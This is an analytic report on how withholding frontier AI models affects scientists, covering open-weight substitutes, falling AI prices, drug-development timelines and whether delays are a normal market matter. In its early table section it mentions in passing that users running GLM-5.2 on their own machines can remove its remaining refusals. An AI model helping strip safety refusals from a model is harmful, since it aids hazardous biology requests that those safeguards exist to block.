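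Commey's model of substitution, which gives each group a rate at which it finds a replacement, also helps to explain why better AI models may not end a biologist's wait. The wait ends only when a single model meets all of the biologist's requirements. Suppose that model j becomes good enough on date Cⱼ, its developer permits the task from date Pⱼ, and the biologist has the means to run it from date Rⱼ. The wait then ends on the earliest value of max(Cⱼ, Pⱼ, Rⱼ) across all models. If a developer never permits the task, Pⱼ is infinite, and making that model better or cheaper cannot shorten the wait.

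For a drug designer without approval, the routes looked like this in early December 2026:

| Model | Good enough? | Permits the work? | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Limited by safeguards | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Only after approval |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Often | Yes, as a hosted copy |

OpenAI also restricts its newest biology model to approved organisations and has safeguards on its general models. Grok 4.7 refused most of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's test. Open-weight models are therefore the main general-purpose option for people without approval. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can also remove its remaining refusals.

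CAISI's biology test measured how often the models answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Anthropic's protein-design comparison has no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or any open-weight model. The general lag of four to eight months is a reasonable first guess for biology, but an open-weight model could be much further behind on a skill that its developers have not tried to teach it. Specialised models such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the structures of biological molecules, can do part of a drug designer's job, but they do not plan the experiments or read the literature.

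Governments could block open-weight releases too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models did not appear to cover open-source ones, but Axios wrote in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them. Governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so new rules would mainly affect how soon later models reach the biologists who rely on open weights.

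## How fast does the price of a given capability fall?

The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about five- to tenfold a year, according to the most detailed recent estimate. The cost of using the very best model has not fallen in the same way, because newer models often use more tokens on a hard task. If the price of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, a laboratory that waits 63 days saves about a quarter to a third of its AI bill, but only if someone releases a comparable, cheaper model in the meantime. Unless the bill is large, the laboratory will usually gain more by getting its results two months earlier.

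### Three kinds of price

Developers list prices per token, with one rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). The cost of a task is the number of input tokens times the input rate, plus the number of output tokens times the output rate. The constant-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a fixed level of performance on a given date.

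These prices can move in different directions. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs $1. Its successor costs $8 per million tokens and, at its highest reasoning setting, uses 200,000 tokens on the same task, for $1.60. At a lower setting, it matches the old model's work with 50,000 tokens, for $0.40. The token price has fallen by 20 percent and the constant-capability price by 60 percent, but a user who always chooses the highest setting pays 60 percent more.

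The venture capital firm a16z gave an early example of how fast the price of a given capability falls. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42 on a test of general knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open-weight model matched that score for $0.06 per million tokens. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or about tenfold a year.

### Five- to tenfold a year

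In *The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the cost of achieving a fixed test score falls. They took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website between April 2024 and November 2025, then multiplied them by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded when it ran the model on a test. This gives the cost of completing the whole test, so a model with a low price per token can still count as expensive if it reasons at great length.

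They then fitted the equation log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × t, where t is time in years and the score is on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient β₂ shows how cost changes over time among models with the same score. For their main estimates, they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would not choose such a model.

| Test | Yearly fall, all models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
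|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| Software engineering | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | No estimate |

The interval for software engineering is wide enough to include the possibility that the price did not fall at all. When the researchers included models that were poor value, the fall slowed to 3.8-fold for science and 7.0-fold for mathematics. A laboratory that stays with a model out of habit may therefore save much less than the main estimates suggest.

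To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues used the open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should already keep their prices close to the cost of running them. If so, their prices fall only because hardware and algorithms improve, and any faster fall among all models comes from growing competition. For the science questions, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Competition: 5.3 divided by 4.6 gives a factor of about 1.15 a year.
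2. Hardware: the researchers assume that it gets 30 percent cheaper each year, a factor of about 1.43.
3. Algorithms: 4.6 divided by 1.43 leaves a factor of about 3.2.

The three factors multiply to 5.3. For mathematics, the algorithms factor is almost the same, at 3.3, but the competition factor is 2.5. The hardware figure is plausible. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, a growth rate of about 1.5 times a year.

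The figure for algorithms is less certain, because it is what remains after subtracting the other two. If companies that host open-weight models cut their profit margins during the period, the effect of those cuts would be included in the figure. "Algorithms" here also covers better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of a model for each token.

### Why Epoch AI's range is so wide

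Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It chose several levels of performance on each of six tests. For each level, it listed the models that set a new low price for reaching it and fitted a trend to those prices.

The fastest and slowest trends both end with the same model, Phi 4, which cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024. The 900-fold trend starts with GPT-4o's score on the science questions, which cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024. The price of reaching that score fell about 62-fold in seven months, and 900-fold is the fitted rate for a full year, based on only four models. The 9-fold trend starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a programming test, which cost $3.25 in June 2023 and fell 27-fold in price over 18 months. Much of the range therefore comes from when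 each trend started and from converting a fall over a few months into a yearly rate.

The fastest trends all began after January 2024. When Epoch excluded earlier data, the median rose to 200-fold, but Epoch doubted whether such rapid falls would last. Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because their price per token is a poor guide to their cost. Gundlach and colleagues included these models, covered a later period and had almost ten times as many models for each test, so their lower estimate is a better guide for a laboratory.

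Both studies found that prices fall faster for high levels of performance than for low ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. The price of a newly released frontier capability may therefore fall faster than average at first.

Du (2026) found slower price declines than earlier studies, but it tracked the price of each class of model, and the models in each class improved over time. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold per year. Prices of flagship models showed almost no trend. A customer who always buys the current mid-range model pays about a third less each year and gets a better model as well.

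One comparison fits the faster estimates. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on its release on 24 July, 45 days after Claude Fable 5 came out. At their highest settings, Opus 5 scored 63 on its index for $2.34 a task, and Fable 5 scored 62 for $3.14. The price of Fable 5's level of performance had fallen by about a quarter in those 45 days. If that pace continued for a year, the price would fall to about one-eleventh of its starting level, though one pair of models can't establish a trend.

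### What the best model costs

Anthropic's prices for its top models fell twice between April and November 2026. The table gives them per million tokens.

| Model | Date | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | $25 | $125 | — |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
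| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

Anthropic charged the Project Glasswing partners the April price but committed $100 million in credits to the programme, so partners may have paid little. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) confirms that the base price stayed the same in September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November price for the public model, and the company's Mythos 5.2 page lists the same price for vetted users.

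In September, Anthropic cut the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed, by 75 percent. This price matters for AI agents because they work in many steps and send everything they have read back to the model at each one. The Free Press Journal reported that Fable 5.1 would cost about 25 percent less than Fable 5 for typical work, and up to 45 percent less for work that relies heavily on agents.

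Artificial Analysis (2026) instead found that Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5 at its highest setting, $3.76 against $3.14. The cheaper cached input saved about $1.40 a task, or 27 percent, which is close to the reported saving. But Fable 5.1 also wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens, which outweighed the saving. One setting lower, it scored 65 for $2.72, so users could still get better performance than Fable 5's for 13 percent less.

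The changes in November were similarly mixed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported a 20 percent price cut. However, CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking such costs, cites Artificial Analysis measurements in which Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 a task at its highest setting, about twice as much as Fable 5.1. (These tasks come from a newer version of the index, so their costs can't be compared with the September ones.) At the default setting, Fable 5.2 cost $9.08 a task, about a third as much as at the highest setting, and scored 62 instead of 65.

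Fable 5.2's default setting also beat Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 59 for $10.04 at its highest setting, even though Fable 5.2's tokens cost twice as much. A model with cheaper tokens can therefore cost more to reach a given level.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, over a longer period, the cost of running their tests on whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They warn that if this continues, only people and organisations with large budgets may be able to use the best models.

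Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, after 5,000 engineers began using a coding agent. He cites an estimate that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot exchange. If the price of a unit of work falls by 90 percent but a job takes 50 units instead of one, the bill still rises fivefold.

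A laboratory that doesn't need the best model can avoid much of this cost. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on an index of business work, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03 and scored 12 points lower. Whether those 12 points are worth a hundredfold price difference depends on the research. Mistakes in sorting papers by topic are easy to correct, but choosing the wrong molecule to make could waste months of laboratory work.

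### When does it pay to wait?

If a task costs P today and prices fall by a factor of g each year, the task will cost P/gᵗ after t years. Suppose a laboratory has $10,000 for AI work and each task costs $10 today.

| When the work starts | Cost per task, g = 5 | Tasks it can afford | Cost per task, g = 10 | Tasks it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10.00 | 1,000 | $10.00 | 1,000 |
| After 63 days | $7.57 | 1,320 | $6.72 | 1,488 |
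| After six months | $4.47 | 2,236 | $3.16 | 3,162 |

A 63-day wait lowers the price by 24 percent if g is 5 and by 33 percent if g is 10. A six-month wait lowers it by 55 and 68 percent, respectively. The laboratory can keep the savings if it needs exactly 1,000 tasks, or spend them on more research if it could use more than 1,000.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the saving, P(1 − g⁻ᵗ), is greater than the value of having the results earlier. Suppose each week of delay costs the laboratory $1,000 because a researcher can't start the next experiment. Waiting 63 days would cost $9,000 and save only about $2,400 to $3,300, so the laboratory would do better to start now. Waiting would become worthwhile if the AI bill were more than about $37,000 with g at 5, or $27,000 with g at 10. It makes more sense to delay cataloguing an old archive of images, which can use a great many tokens and may have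 no deadline, than an analysis that a team needs to plan next month's work.

A laboratory can often save more by changing how it uses a model than by waiting for a new one. Anthropic halves the price of Fable 5.2 for customers who submit requests in batches and can wait up to 24 hours for answers. Prices would take about five months to fall by half if g is 5, or almost four months if g is 10. A laboratory can also test a small sample at several settings first, and pay for the highest setting only if the results are noticeably better.

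Real prices drop in steps, although the formula describes a smooth fall. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in which a developer changed a closed model's price after release. Customers usually save by switching to a newer model, so a laboratory that waits 63 days may see no price change or a very large one. Switching also takes work, because a group that has checked one model's accuracy on its own data has to repeat the check on the next.

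### Withholding a model can delay the fall in price

Prices fall mainly when new models come out, so a developer that postpones a release can also postpone the price cut. Claude Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens. Its public counterpart, Fable 5, cost $10, a 60 percent cut that took effect the same day the public got access.

Suppose that a withheld model is the only one at its level, and that its late release makes every cheaper successor equally late. Outsiders then get no discount for waiting. If g is 5, a 63-day delay means that they pay 32 percent more on any date after the release than they would have paid without the delay. If g is 10, they pay 49 percent more.

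The real effect is probably smaller, because some causes of falling prices don't depend on the release. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, by about 6 percent over 63 days at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, and the developer can use the time to make the model cheaper to run. But distillation slows without public access, and so does competition, since nobody has to undercut a product that isn't on sale. If rivals release comparable models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 for many tasks, prices can still keep falling.

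This makes the delay more harmful in subjects where every comparable model is restricted. A drug designer without approval to use Mythos 5.2 gains nothing when its price falls, and has to pay the price of the best model that will do the work.

### Free seats and credits

Subsidies can lower the price for scientists immediately. Anthropic's 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists remove most of the reason to wait for a cheaper model. A premium team seat normally costs $125 a month, according to CloudZero, so a scientist who pays $15 for a comparable seat saves $1,320 a year.

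The project credits, worth up to $50,000, suit larger jobs. CloudZero describes an agent that works through 40 steps, rereads its instructions at each one and writes 300,000 tokens. This costs $16.10 with Fable 5.2, so the maximum credit would pay for about 3,100 such runs. That is a lot for one group, but a project that needs the highest setting on long tasks could use up the credit much sooner.

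The seat programme is small compared with the $100 million in credits for Glasswing. Even if every scientist took a $15 seat, the discounts would be worth about $13 million a year at list prices, not counting project credits. Anthropic says it plans to extend the programme well beyond the first 10,000 seats.

The subsidies also leave out some of the scientists who most need help. Heads of research groups can add their members to a plan, but independent scientists can't register, and a virologist with a free seat was still limited to Opus models. The offer ends after a year. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a group could then buy the same quality of work for 10 to 20 percent of today's price, but it might have to pay full price for the newest model.

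## Would a delayed model delay new medicines?

If a useful AI model came out 63 days late, most new medicines would probably arrive less than 63 days late, and many would not be late at all. AI saves the most time while scientists are designing a drug, which then typically spends about ten years in human trials and review. A short delay can still become a long one if it causes a company to miss a funding round or the start of a trial. Medical advice doesn't go through years of trials and review, so a better model could help patients on the day it comes out.

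### The day-for-day argument

If AI will eventually cure most diseases, delaying it by a day delays every cure by a day, and the people who die on that extra day would otherwise have lived. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, about 150,000 people die worldwide each day, and advanced enough medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. At that rate, a 63-day delay would lead to about 9.5 million more deaths, including about 1.7 million from cancer, which kills almost 10 million people a year.

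These people would die just before the cures arrived, perhaps many years after the delay, so nobody could identify them. The Center for Humane Technology, which doubts that AI will cure cancer, says that people who want faster AI development call these deaths the "invisible graveyard".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure appeared. He also expects AI to make most major diseases curable within 5 to 10 years. The timing of any cure matters because some people die of the disease only weeks before it appears.

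Even firm opponents of rapid AI development accept part of this reasoning. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would lead to deaths, unless the AI would have killed the same people anyway.

The argument is weaker for a model that a developer withholds for two months. It concerns AI powerful enough to end most disease, while the models of 2026 help with some of the steps in developing a medicine. It also assumes that each day without a model adds a day to the development of every drug.

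### From target to approval

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Scientists design and test molecules that act on it until they have one worth developing, called the candidate. They test the candidate in animals and then in three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve it.

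The trial and review times below come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The industry figure for finding a candidate comes from *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI. The time for animal tests is a rough estimate from Insilico's schedule.

| Step | Typical time | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | Design and laboratory work |
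| Animal tests and preparation for trials | 1 to 2 years | Experiments and safety rules |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Safety checks in people |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Recruitment and treatment |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | Recruitment and treatment |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | The regulator |

AI could save the most time at the stage in the top row. Insilico says it now reaches a candidate in 13 months on average, which would be 17 to 35 months faster than the industry figure.

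Human trials are not getting faster. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug developers, put the median time from the start of Phase 1 to approval at ten years in 2025 (IQVIA, 2026). Recruiting patients for a trial took a median of more than 16 months. Gaps between trials added up to 17 months per programme in 2024 (IQVIA, 2025) and grew by three months in 2025.

A 63-day wait is 1.7 percent of a ten-year drug development programme. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the median programme took 8.9 years in 2024. The median rose to about ten years in a single year, an increase more than six times as long as the 63-day wait. Part of that increase may only reflect which drugs finished in each year.

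*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the agency's median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months after 2012, so even an instant decision would save less than a year. After approval, companies still have to manufacture the drug and sell it where patients live. Of the 79 new substances that reached patients in 2025, companies launched 30 only in China.

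### Rentosertib

AI currently determines little of a drug's timetable, as rentosertib shows. Rentosertib is Insilico's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder. The company used its own specialised AI tools to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule, so holding back a general model such as Claude Fable 5 would not have stopped the project.

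Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019. In an early Phase 2 trial that ran from June 2023 to August 2024, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the groups were small and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

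Phase 3 began two years later. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose, and the lead investigator expected approval in three to four years if all went well. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's schedule for 320 patients at about 50 sites. Counted from the first dose, it runs as follows:

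| Stage | Planned end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | November 2028 | 26 months |
| Treatment of the last patient | November 2029 | 12 months |
| First results | December 2029 | 1 month |
| Application for approval | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulatory review | September 2030 | 6 months |

An AI model can't shorten the 12 months of treatment, because doctors have to see what happens to the patients' lungs over a year. Recruiting patients 10 percent faster would save about 72 days, more than offsetting a 63-day delay. Six months for the review looks optimistic compared with the recent median of 9.9 months, so the schedule could easily slip by more than 63 days for reasons unrelated to AI.

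Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before trials, but that once trials begin "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Half of patients with the disease die within about two to four years of diagnosis, so at least half of the people diagnosed when Phase 3 began will probably die before September 2030, even if the drug works and nothing goes wrong.

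### When 63 days stay 63 days

A delay in one step moves the approval date only if the step lies on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole programme ends. Suppose a task takes *a* days with the delayed model and *b* days with the best model the team can already use. If the delayed model comes out *d* days late, the team loses *d* days by waiting for it or *b* − *a* days by starting with the older one. By choosing the faster option, it loses only the smaller of the two.

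For example, if designing a molecule takes 100 days with the new model and 140 with the old one, a 63-day delay in the new model's release sets the team back 40 days. If the trial site would not have been ready until 30 days after the earlier finish date, approval comes only 10 days later. Approval comes the full 63 days later only if using the old model would add at least 63 days, the task is on the critical path, and no other work in the programme could be done in the meantime.

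Some scientists do face those conditions. If the public models block a drug designer's questions, the designer may have no adequate substitute, and then *d* has no known end date.

The formula also treats both models' molecules as equally good. If the older model leads a company to choose a worse candidate, the company may spend ten years testing a drug that fails. A short delay in releasing the newer model could then set a medicine back by far more than 63 days, though few teams would know at the time that a better candidate was possible.

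Fixed starting dates can hide a delay or enlarge it. If a hospital starts new trials only on 1 January and 1 July, a 63-day delay affects some drugs and not others. A drug due on 1 March is ready on 3 May and still starts its trial in July. A drug due on 20 June is ready on 22 August and has to wait until January, six months later than planned. If companies finish at random times, about a third of them miss their date and lose six months while the others lose nothing, so the average loss is still about 63 days.

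A backlog of drugs changes that average. If other candidates are waiting for the hospital's staff and patients, one of them takes the empty place and the hospital tests as many drugs as before. The company that missed its turn loses time, but patients as a whole lose only the difference in benefit between getting one drug first and getting the other. The long gaps between trials can also absorb a delay if a company is waiting for money or permission rather than for work a model could do.

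The need to raise money can have the opposite effect. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* examined nine companies that had each won a drug approval. The median amount raised was $108 million before Phase 1 and $246 million between the starts of Phase 2 and Phase 3. A start-up that has no drug candidate to show investors in time may have to wait months for another chance to raise money, or close. The study can't show how often this happens, because all nine companies survived.

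### What current models add

Anthropic estimates that Claude Mythos 5 made parts of the company's own drug design work about ten times faster. The estimate covers only some design tasks and doesn't measure how soon a medicine reaches patients. Even if AI made all of the design work, from target to candidate, ten times faster, a process with three years of design, one year of animal tests and ten years of trials and review would still take 11.3 years instead of 14.

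The model worked without human help on 14 protein targets and produced what Anthropic considered strong candidates for nine. In laboratory tests, nearly half of the designs by its successor, Mythos 5.1, attached to their targets. But a molecule that attaches to its target can still be toxic, break down too quickly or fail to help the patient.

Anthropic's scientists also compared biological hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Mythos 5's to those of Opus models about 80 percent of the time. They were judging how promising the ideas looked. One hypothesis, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, has stronger support because an independent laboratory reached the same conclusion.

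Clinical evidence is still limited. IQVIA found that 75 percent of recent AI-enabled drug programmes at small and new companies succeeded in Phase 1, a higher rate than similar companies had without AI. But Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and the companies that use AI may differ in other ways. According to Insilico, no drug discovered with AI had passed all its clinical trials by mid-2025.

AI could also save time on paperwork late in development, when a saved day is more likely to bring approval a day closer. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports Anthropic's claim that its models cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes." People still have to check the reports. Rentosertib's schedule has only three months between the first results and the application, so AI could save at most three months there.

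### Patients who need advice now

Doctors can use a better answer from a new model the same day, without waiting for clinical trials, so the loss from a delay grows with each day and each patient. If doctors asked a model about 100,000 difficult cases a day, and a withheld model would correctly diagnose an additional 1 percent of them, a 63-day delay would mean 63,000 missed diagnoses, ranging from harmless to fatal. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real difference between withheld and public models in medical care.

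Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, argues that caution about AI is already harming patients. He runs a company that assembles medical records, so he has a business interest, but he cites serious evidence. In a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support, screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers without increasing false alarms. It also reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44 percent.

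Newton also cites an AI system that researchers used in five American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among patients the system flagged, sepsis deaths were 18.7 percent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison wasn't randomised, so patients who got a quick response may also have been on better-staffed wards.

Both tools are specialised systems that hospitals can use whether or not a developer releases its newest general model. Newton asks people who want to slow only frontier models to exempt medicine explicitly. His evidence is therefore a good argument against slowing all medical AI, but it is little help in estimating the harm from withholding Mythos Preview for 63 days.

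Patients and their families use general chatbots. Flinn (2026), in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*, found that carers increasingly use them for referrals, appointments and forms, more than to decide on treatment. Older models can already do much of this administrative work. The loss from a delay is likely to be greatest for patients with a rare or confusing illness whose doctors have run out of ideas. A slightly better model might matter a great deal to them.

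### Counting the harm on both sides

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic. She has much to gain from faster cures because she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before she wrote the essay. Amodei once mentored her, when both hoped to use AI to detect cancer.

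Pierson expects AI to contribute to a cure, but not soon enough that she would stake her life on it. Cancer researchers have limited data and rely on experiments and trials that "cannot run at silicon speeds", whereas a program can play endless games of chess against itself. She also thinks scientists have yet to make full use of existing tools such as AlphaFold. She hopes for delays because she believes society isn't ready for the wider effects of more powerful AI.

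Constantin reports that Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, likewise called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness within ten years. He was answering Amodei, who had told potential investors that such diseases would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. At the current median pace, a drug that enters Phase 1 today will win approval in about ten years. Amodei's date therefore requires much faster trials, or cures that are already being tested in people. One reader of the Planned Obsolescence post suggested that very advanced AI might find reliable ways to test drugs without human trials, which would remove the main bottleneck. No current model can do this.

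Pierson argues for slowing the creation of more powerful AI, but a developer could do that and still give cancer researchers access to finished models. If existing tools are underused, giving more scientists access to them could bring medical benefits while the next generation is delayed. Her argument is weaker on the medical benefits of more powerful AI, because even a small chance of an earlier cure is valuable when so many people have cancer.

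In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to put both sides into one calculation. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the risk that AI kills everyone, launching it at once gives people more expected years of life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

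The comparison changes if waiting can make AI safer. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is usually zero to a couple of months if the initial risk is low, and often several years if it is higher. For many of the model's settings, he favours developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, which resembles delayed release. He counts only the interests of people alive today, so including future generations would strengthen the case for caution.

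Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 10.7 million in 63 days, or 0.13 percent of the world's population. Even a 63-day wait that delayed every cure by 63 days would prevent more expected deaths among people now alive than it caused if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.13 percentage points.

For the models of 2026, the more immediate danger is misuse, which can come from the same ability that makes a model useful. Mythos 5 was good at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Scientists use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but Anthropic warned that the skill could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

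Suppose withholding a model causes 1,000 deaths because medicines arrive later and people get worse medical advice. Withholding it still saves lives on balance if it reduces the probability of a pandemic that would kill ten million people by more than 0.01 percentage points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either the deaths or the reduction in risk. If the people most likely to cause such a pandemic already have a substitute for the model, the reduction could be close to zero, and even a small number of deaths from withholding the model would outweigh it.

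## Is waiting for a model a normal market matter?

Some delays are a normal market matter. A scientist who waits 13 days for a model that then goes on sale to everyone has much the same complaint as someone whose new laptop ships late. The comparison fails when the scientist can't buy early access, when competitors already have the model, or when nobody knows how long the restriction will last. Biologists without approval faced all three problems in 2026.

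### The argument

Someone who sees a delay as an ordinary market matter could argue as follows:

1. No company owes anyone a product by a certain date.
2. While users wait, they keep the models they already had.
3. The wait is short compared with a research project.
4. The same capability soon arrives from another company, better and cheaper.
5. A delay therefore costs scientists little more than any product cycle does.

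This is a reconstruction. Its parts appear separately, sometimes in the work of people who would reject the conclusion.

The law firm CMS's briefing *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes release as broadly at the company's discretion. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said in July that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* also says that Anthropic made its own decision about Claude Mythos Preview, but treats this as a failure of government.

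Gould and Bostock (2026) note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers at AI companies can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. A chemist waiting for a new model can do the same.

It is unclear who compared the wait for a model with the length of a research project, but drug development supports the comparison, since a 63-day wait is 1.7 percent of a ten-year programme.

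*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, claims that the capability will soon be available elsewhere. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are 6 to 9 months behind the frontier, and predicts an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. But the essay uses this claim to argue against restrictions. If everyone will soon have the capability, withholding the model hardly hurts users but also prevents little harm.

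### Hardbacks and paperbacks

The argument has some support in economics, because sellers often make some customers wait. A publisher sells an expensive hardback first and a cheap paperback later. Keen readers buy the hardback, patient readers wait, and the publisher earns more than it would at a single price.

Suppose a company would pay up to $100 for a new tool today but only $40 in six months, because its need is urgent. A university laboratory would pay up to $40 today or $35 in six months. If the seller has to choose one price, it earns the most by charging $100 and selling only to the company, since a price of $40 would bring in only $80 from both. If it can instead charge $93 today and $34 in six months, the company buys now, because waiting would save it $59 but make the tool worth $60 less to it. The laboratory buys later, and the seller earns $127 in total. In this example, the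 laboratory gets the tool only because the seller can make it wait.

AI companies have similarly long released a new model and then lowered the price of earlier ones, or offered smaller, cheaper versions, according to Mills (2026) in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*. Many customers don't insist on the best model. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in August to the mid-40s by early October. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said open-source and cheaper models were helping businesses limit their spending.

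However, customers who choose cheaper models don't necessarily wait long for them. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that most of the AI traffic measured by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, ran on models less than two months old. A 63-day wait would therefore be long for these customers. Vercel mainly serves software developers, who can often switch models by changing a line of code. A laboratory that has to test each new model on its own data would probably switch less often.

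### Money can't buy early access

In April 2026, no laboratory outside Project Glasswing could buy access to Claude Mythos Preview at any price. By contrast, anyone can buy a hardback, and in the example, a laboratory with an urgent problem could decide that the tool was worth $93 after all and buy it on the first day.

Anthropic chose its early-access partners for the software they protect, not for what they would pay. Schneier on Security reported that they included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The partners' list price was higher than the later public price, but the early access still differed from a hardback edition, which goes first to readers willing to pay more.

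When a company vets customers instead of rationing by price, access depends on who they are rather than on how much they want the product and how much money they have. A scientist with an urgent project may therefore have to wait while someone with a trivial one goes ahead.

Defenders of vetting can reply that ordinary markets also restrict dangerous goods. A hospital needs a licence to hold radioactive material, and a farmer may need one to buy certain pesticides. Few people would call these markets abnormal just because buyers need a licence as well as money.

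This is a good reply where vetting works like a licence, with published conditions and a way to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some conditions for their biology programmes, though independent scientists have few ways to apply. The government's clearance of GPT-5.6 customers was much less like a licence. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got the model at first, and that OpenAI didn't disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were. A laboratory therefore couldn't guess the criteria from who had been approved.

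Governments license radioactive material because it can hurt people, not because hospitals can easily wait for it. Someone who defends a delayed release by comparing it to licensing therefore has to show that the delay prevents enough harm to justify the burden on honest users, rather than just point out that products are often late.

### When a government orders the wait

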